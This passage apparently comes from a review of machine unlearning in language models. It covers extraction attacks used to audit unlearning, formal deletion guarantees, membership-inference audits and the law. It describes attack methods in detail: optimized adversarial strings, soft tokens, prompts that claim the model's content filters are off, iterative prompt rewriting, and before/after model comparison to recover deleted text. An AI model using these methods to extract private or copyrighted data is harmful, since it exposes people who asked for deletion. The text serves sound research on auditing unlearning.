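The string had room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contained them. The attackers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. The other answers could have entered the string from the original model, because Enhanced GCG favors strings that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's.

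Feng and colleagues tested whether a string optimized on a model can pick up answers from it. They trained a small Llama model on the test until it overfitted, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimize a string. When they gave the string to the same model without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried answers across, or it may have helped the second model use biology it had already learned. Trying a string optimized on a model that had not trained on the test would help distinguish between these explanations.

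The score also depends on the answer format. With the Enhanced GCG string, the unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer out. A letter score well above that of a proper control would still show that information remained, but a copyright owner cares more about what the model can write.

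A model that does poorly at choosing the letter of the correct answer may also still hold the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. A Chinese news report on their work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. Some of the models did little better than chance at choosing the correct letter. Yet 14 of the 23 models gave the text of the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Measuring these probabilities doesn't teach the model anything, although some of the top-ranked answers could be good guesses.

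Shone and Dunlap also found that unlearning shifted the models' internal activations in a consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. For two of the unlearning methods, canceling this shift raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. A single adjustment applied to every question is unlikely to have supplied the answers to a 1,987-question test. The test covered hazardous knowledge rather than memorized text, but the result is more direct evidence of hidden content than a long optimized prompt can provide.

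### Soft-token attacks

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Someone with access to the weights can bypass real tokens and directly adjust these vectors, then called soft tokens, until the model outputs a chosen text. Earlier work used soft tokens to extract supposedly forgotten content from unlearned models, including the Harry Potter model, and took the results as evidence that unlearning had failed.

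Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the attack on models that had never learned the content. They appended soft tokens to TOFU questions, optimized them for up to 3,000 steps and, if that failed, doubled their number. These are the average numbers of soft tokens that they needed to get the correct answers from Llama 2:

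| Model | Soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 3.34 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 3.11 |
| Trained to refuse | 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A model never trained on the invented authors produced their biographies about as easily as one that had been.

Chen and colleagues then used soft tokens to make a model output random strings. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A random string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits (150 × log₂ 94). The model could not have learned those bits in training, so the optimized vector must have supplied them. The attacker has to know the target text beforehand, and the optimization encodes it in the input.

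The Harry Potter model needed an average of 4.1 to 6.5 soft tokens, depending on the prompt format. Llama 3, which had not unlearned the books, needed 5.6. Soft tokens therefore cannot show whether the unlearning worked, but Chen and colleagues found other evidence against the Harry Potter method. When they used the model in a chat format, rewording the prompts by hand was enough to make it reveal all the supposedly forgotten information.

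### The adversarial compression ratio

With verbatim text, it is possible to compare how much goes into the model with how much comes out. The adversarial compression ratio of a text *y* is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where *x*\* is the shortest prompt that makes model *M* output exactly *y* under greedy decoding. Both lengths are in tokens, and the prompt must consist of real tokens, so the thousands of numbers in soft tokens don't count as a short prompt. If a 10-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, the ratio is 10, and the prompt is too short to contain the passage word for word.

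The model must have filled in the rest, but some of it may have been predictable rather than memorized. Suppose a model that has never seen a 100-token passage needs an average of 3 bits per token to specify it, or 300 bits in all. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each prompt token can carry about 15 bits, so in principle a 20-token prompt would be enough, giving a ratio of passage length to prompt length of 5. Real prompts are probably much less efficient, but a retrained model's ratio on the same passage is still a better baseline than 1.

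An earlier study cited by Feng and colleagues found that the ratio for Harry Potter material was unchanged in Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model. That is better evidence that content survived than the soft-token results. A low ratio is much weaker evidence that content is gone, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt or the model may know the content without being able to recite it. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning failed if text still counts as memorized, but they treat a low ratio as inconclusive.

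The ratio is of little use for isolated facts such as birth years, which are shorter than almost any prompt that could elicit them. When Feng and colleagues adapted the measure to quiz questions, the comparison between RMU and NPO changed with the answer format. In one format, correct answers even appeared easier to elicit after NPO than from the original model.

### The Microsoft and UMass study

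*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, shows how much can depend on a missing control. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget two of them using NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers. They then attacked each unlearned model on 40 questions with eight kinds of prompts, including some that invoked academic research and some that told the model its content filters were off.

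| Model | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality is the p-value from a comparison with a retrained model, so 1 is the best score. With only 40 questions, even a high value is weak evidence that the models match.

The attacks extracted almost as much from the unlearned models as from the original. But Gupta and colleagues report no attack on a model retrained without the data, even though forget quality already uses one as its reference. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the success rates how much content was still in the weights. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post about the study, presents the result more narrowly, as a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery. That claim needs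 the same comparison, because some of the successful attacks could reflect lucky guesses rather than recovered data.

The definition of success makes the omission more serious. Another language model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. TOFU's correct answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a wrong answer can look similar. In one case, an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model called them an architect and a journalist, and the response scored 0.739. A retrained model could easily make up a similar answer.

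This example comes from an audit of ten responses, in which a member of the team assessed each one without seeing the judge's score and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge also counted as a leak a false claim that an author wrote about computer programming, which it scored at 0.213, and missed a real disclosure, which it scored at 0.190. The researchers picked the ten cases to cover a range of methods and scores, so the audit does not give an error rate for the whole study. Two of the five leaks on which the judge and the auditor agreed were also easy to guess. One was that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male, and the other was a vague statement about how an author's LGBTQ+ identity had influenced his work, in reply to a question that already mentioned that identity.

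A stricter criterion might have produced much lower numbers. Gupta and colleagues adapted their attack from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make it more effective. *REBEL* allowed up to 4,220 prompts per question and showed the prompt-writing model the hidden answer, which could let clues get into the prompts. Even so, its success rates on TOFU ranged from 8.25 to 60 percent, with 16.5 percent for RMU. Its judge did not count responses scoring around 0.8 as leaks if they were still ambiguous. The two studies also used different models and forget sets, so the gap between 16.5 and 84.3 percent for RMU may have several causes.

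The example that Gupta and colleagues showcase is unconvincing because the name in the question hints at the answer. They asked the SimNPO model, which had a forget quality of 0.999, for the city and country where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Its answer, "Kuwait City, Kuwait", was exactly correct. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had never been trained on data about him would probably have given the same answer.

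The audit contains better evidence. One prompt asked the NPO model how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his writing. The model reproduced the 27-word answer from the forget set verbatim, including his father's artistic skills, his mother's expertise in sociology and their effects on his style. The prompt contained none of those details. Guesswork is very unlikely to produce a match that long, so the NPO model almost certainly still held that sentence.

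## Can unlearning guarantee privacy?

A successful attack can prove that a model still holds a sentence, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the sentence is gone, because someone may invent a better attack. A person who asks a company to delete their medical history wants protection from future attacks too, which requires a mathematical guarantee about the deletion method. Such guarantees exist, but rarely for large language models.

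The strictest definition is exact unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) require that training on some data and then deleting it yield the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Retraining from scratch without the deleted data meets the requirement automatically.

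A looser version permits a small difference. Let *U* be the model after unlearning and *R* the retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a removal (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with *U* and *R* exchanged. Roughly speaking, δ is the probability that the e^ε limit fails. If both numbers are zero, the removal is exact.

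Suppose an attacker has a model and thinks it equally likely that the developer trained it on Anna's record and then removed the record, or that the developer never used the record. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two histories give to this particular model. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?*, a short online explainer, derives the same limit for differential privacy, a related guarantee about training. At ε = 1, even odds can rise to 2.72 to 1, so a belief of 50 percent can rise to

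$$\frac{e}{1+e}\approx 73\%.$$

It can rise to only 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1, but it can reach 99.3 percent at ε = 5, which provides almost no protection.

The definition uses probabilities because closeness between two sets of weights is not enough. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. An unlearning method might shrink that weight almost to zero. The result would be very close to the retrained model, but the leftover value would still reveal that the record was used in training.

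### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method of exact deletion that takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Each record affects only one model, so deleting the record means retraining only that model. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then resume from the last save before the deleted record was added.

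With the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting 8 records from a dataset of purchases was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, deleting 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

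The savings from sharding shrink as deletion requests accumulate because the requests hit different shards. If 8 requests fall at random among 20 shards, they affect about 7 shards on average, while 39 requests affect about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

The guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without regard to the models already published, a condition that *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines. If some people request deletion because of what a model revealed about them, their requests may depend on how the data was split into shards. If so, the remaining data is no longer split at random, whereas retraining from scratch would use a new random split.

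### Why the guarantees rarely reach language models

Sharding works poorly for language models. With 20 shards, each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the ImageNet result suggests that such a split hurts performance most on difficult tasks. The developer would also have to run all 20 models to produce each token.

Most certified methods need a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, and only a handful of recent ones do without it, according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). Guo and colleagues, for example, estimate how the weights would have differed without a record and correct them in one step. They also add random noise to the loss during the original training to hide the small error that remains after the correction. Their proof covers linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point, so they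 can calculate roughly where retraining would end. A language model's loss has a far more complicated shape, and retraining could end in many different places.

Training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model. Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained this way already satisfies their definition of removal, so it doesn't need to change when a deletion request arrives. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the record can still have a small effect, whereas forgetting requires that it have none. Most differentially private models also lose a lot of accuracy, even at large values of ε.

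### Auditing the procedure

A developer who has deleted someone's data may still need to prove it. The model's weights are not enough proof, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021).

A dishonest developer could forge a training log because different batches of data can produce the same training step. In gradient descent, each step averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples. Suppose Anna's record would raise a certain weight by 2 and the other record in the batch would raise it by 4. The average is 3. Two other records with changes of 1 and 5 would give the same average, and so the same step. The developer could replace every batch in the log that contains Anna's record with one that has nearly the same average. The new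 log would show a plausible training history without her record, but the model would be unchanged.

A real substitute has to match across all the weights at once, but Thudi and colleagues found substitutes that were close enough for standard models and datasets. They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about which algorithm it ran and on what data. They suggest verifiable computation, which comprises techniques for proving that a computer carried out a particular calculation.

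The formal definitions also apply to unlearning procedures rather than individual models. ε depends on the probabilities of all the models that a procedure could produce, so nobody can determine it from a single model. However, if a model reproduces a long passage that its developer says was deleted, the deletion probably failed, unless the retain set contained another copy.

### Membership inference as an audit

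An auditor who can run the unlearning procedure repeatedly can also test it, usually with membership inference. If an attacker can distinguish deleted texts from texts the model never saw, the deletion was incomplete.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* that most of these tests are too easy to pass. Ordinary texts resemble one another, so a model may be as confident about a movie review it never saw as about one from its training data. The test then finds little difference between the two even before unlearning.

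Their own audit, U-LiRA+, uses texts with deliberately wrong labels, such as "I love this movie so much!" marked as negative. A model is unlikely to predict that label unless it trained on the example. The auditor adds half of the mislabeled texts to the training data, trains the model and then makes it unlearn them, while keeping the other half out. For each text, the auditor also trains two groups of comparison models. One group learns the text and then unlearns it, and the other trains without it. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group's confidence scores and checks which curve better matches the score of the model under test.

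Du and colleagues tried this on models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion weights, fine-tuned to classify comments by the writer's age or income. They measured the share of deleted texts an audit could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of unseen texts. In one test of gradient ascent, an older audit without mislabeled texts identified 21.01 percent before unlearning and 1.63 percent afterward, so unlearning appeared to have worked. But U-LiRA+ still identified 17.23 percent after unlearning. With 1,000 deleted and 1,000 unseen texts, it would correctly identify about 172 and wrongly flag one. A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would allow far fewer correct identifications at that error rate. Retraining, by contrast, erased the texts thoroughly.

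Mislabeled texts are a worst case, and most real texts are probably harder to detect. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, since an unusual medical record stands out in the same way. The experiment used classifiers rather than chatbots, and detecting that a text was once in the training data is much easier than extracting it.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use the attacker's success to calculate a lower bound on ε, with 95 percent confidence, which can be compared with the promised guarantee. One method they tested has a proof that holds only for convex losses. On a small image-recognition network, whose loss is not convex, its ε was at least 142.5, so the guarantee gave no meaningful privacy there. Two methods with proofs that cover such networks had very small lower bounds.

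A small value does not prove that deletion worked, because the attack may have been weak. Gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set scored 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text but 79.5 or more on the image network. An auditor who had tested only the Shakespeare model might have approved the method.

### Comparing the models before and after

These guarantees apply only to attackers who have just the unlearned model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker with access to both the original and unlearned models can extract deleted text even after exact unlearning, sometimes more than from the original model alone.

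The attacker starts with the opening of a deleted text and predicts the rest token by token, scoring each candidate as

$$\log p_{\text{after}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{after}}),$$

where the two probabilities come from the retrained and the original model. A value of *w* above 1 exaggerates the difference between them, which is mostly due to the deleted data. At *w* = 2, the formula ranks tokens by *p*²<sub>before</sub>/*p*<sub>after</sub>. Suppose a patient's record breaks off just before the diagnosis. The original model gives "diabetes" 40 percent and "lupus" 30 percent, while the retrained model gives them 50 and 10 percent. The original model alone would choose "diabetes". The combined score is 0.32 for "diabetes" and 0.9 for "lupus", so the attacker chooses "lupus", the word that became less likely after the deletion.

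These are the shares of deleted texts that each approach reproduced exactly:

| Data and model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the data, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model without the forget set. The unlearning was therefore "exact" only for fine-tuning. Access to both fine-tuned models doubled the extraction rate for Phi-1.5 but added little for Llama 2, which had memorized more to begin with.

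The attack requires the weights of both models or token probabilities from both, which can include probabilities saved before the deletion. It also requires the start of each text, usually the first half. Anyone who downloaded an open model before the deletion has the old weights, but a user of a chatbot that returns only text has neither weights nor probabilities. Deleting many texts at once would not hide them, because the size of the forget set made little difference. Adding enough noise during retraining to remove most of the attacker's advantage also erased most of what the model had learned from the retain set.

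Retraining can make it easier to tell which texts a developer deleted. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, an attacker compared each text's loss before and after deletion and was allowed only one mistake. On average, the attacker identified more than 27 deleted texts after retraining but fewer than 5 after gradient ascent. When the attacker used a different measure of confidence, gradient ascent revealed more than retraining.

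*TRACE* (October 2026) is an attack that also compares the two models but needs no part of the deleted text. With the weights of both versions of Llama 2 7B, it exactly reconstructed 90 to 96 percent of the deleted TOFU samples, in batches of eight, across six approximate unlearning methods. After exact retraining, it recovered only a small fraction. The attack can also work from the two models' token probabilities alone, but less well. In one test on a smaller model, the share of exact reconstructions fell from 76 percent with the weights to 55 percent without them.

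### Copies elsewhere in the data

Even a perfect deletion removes only the forget set. If the retain set contains another copy of a deleted text, the retrained model may still memorize it.

Copies spread quickly. Jha and colleagues searched a January 2025 web crawl for the lyrics of "Smile", a song Morgan Wallen released on December 31, 2024. Matches at least 50 words long already covered the entire lyrics, and some of those passages appeared 10,000 times or more. The search could miss copies with different spacing or capitalization, and it could not find paraphrases or translations. They also cite earlier work in which models completed texts word for word even after researchers had removed the exact matches from the training data.

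Deleting all matching text would remove too much. About 20 percent of "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, matches seven-word passages in a corpus that predates it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer that removed every match for the song would also remove the poem. Personal data poses a similar problem, since an address on one deleted page may also be in a directory, a court record and an old forum post.

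Copies also weaken the formal guarantees. If the 147 documents that contain parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" were spread at random over 20 shards, practically every shard would contain at least one, and deleting the song would mean retraining every model. Under differential privacy, the limit for a group of documents is the limit for one document multiplied by the number in the group. An ε of 0.1 for one document becomes 14.7 for all 147, which allows near certainty about whether they were in the training data.

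### What the law might require

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains. The article does not mention model weights, so whether it applies to them depends largely on whether they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

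This standard concerns the risk of extraction and sets no value for ε. It allows approximate methods, but a developer could not rely on a fixed list of questions to show that the risk is small. For instance, people routinely quantize open models, so a developer would have a poor basis for calling a model anonymous if quantizing it to 4 bits reversed the unlearning.

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues emphasize in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that removing data from a model and keeping it out of the model's answers are different goals. A filter can block an answer without changing the model's weights, and a model retrained without a document can still produce something similar by generalizing from other data or drawing on information in a user's prompt.

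Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current copyright law will most likely take a functional approach, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.) In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output. A British court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When Lemley and Cooper wrote, American courts had not yet ruled on whether a model contains a copy, although more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending.

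Under a functional test, approximate unlearning could help a developer even if traces of the text remained in the weights. A novel is not straightforward to extract if recovering it requires further training on its own text, but it might be if compressing the model is enough to recover it.

### Approximate unlearning and output filters

A developer that cannot guarantee deletion can still make leaks rarer. Most people who use a chatbot never fine-tune it or compare it with an older version, so for them the risk depends on how often ordinary questions bring out the memorized text. Approximate unlearning can reduce that sharply with a tiny fraction of the computation retraining requires.

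An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that contains protected text. It needs no forget set because it compares the answer directly with the protected text, regardless of which documents the model learned it from. It also takes effect immediately and doesn't change the model's other abilities. Even the crude name filter that Thaker and colleagues wrote for TOFU caught nearly every question about the forgotten authors.

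A filter that matches exact wording can miss a paraphrase or a translation, and one that matches a name can block answers about everyone who shares it. To filter out private details, the developer has to keep some record of the details it is supposed to erase. And anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the filter.

The case for these measures is therefore strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers. It can combine unlearning with a filter, withhold token probabilities from users, and leave the data out of the next model it trains from scratch. That last step fully removes the data from the new model, at little extra cost, if the company has found every copy. If a model's weights are public, people can keep using the old version indefinitely.
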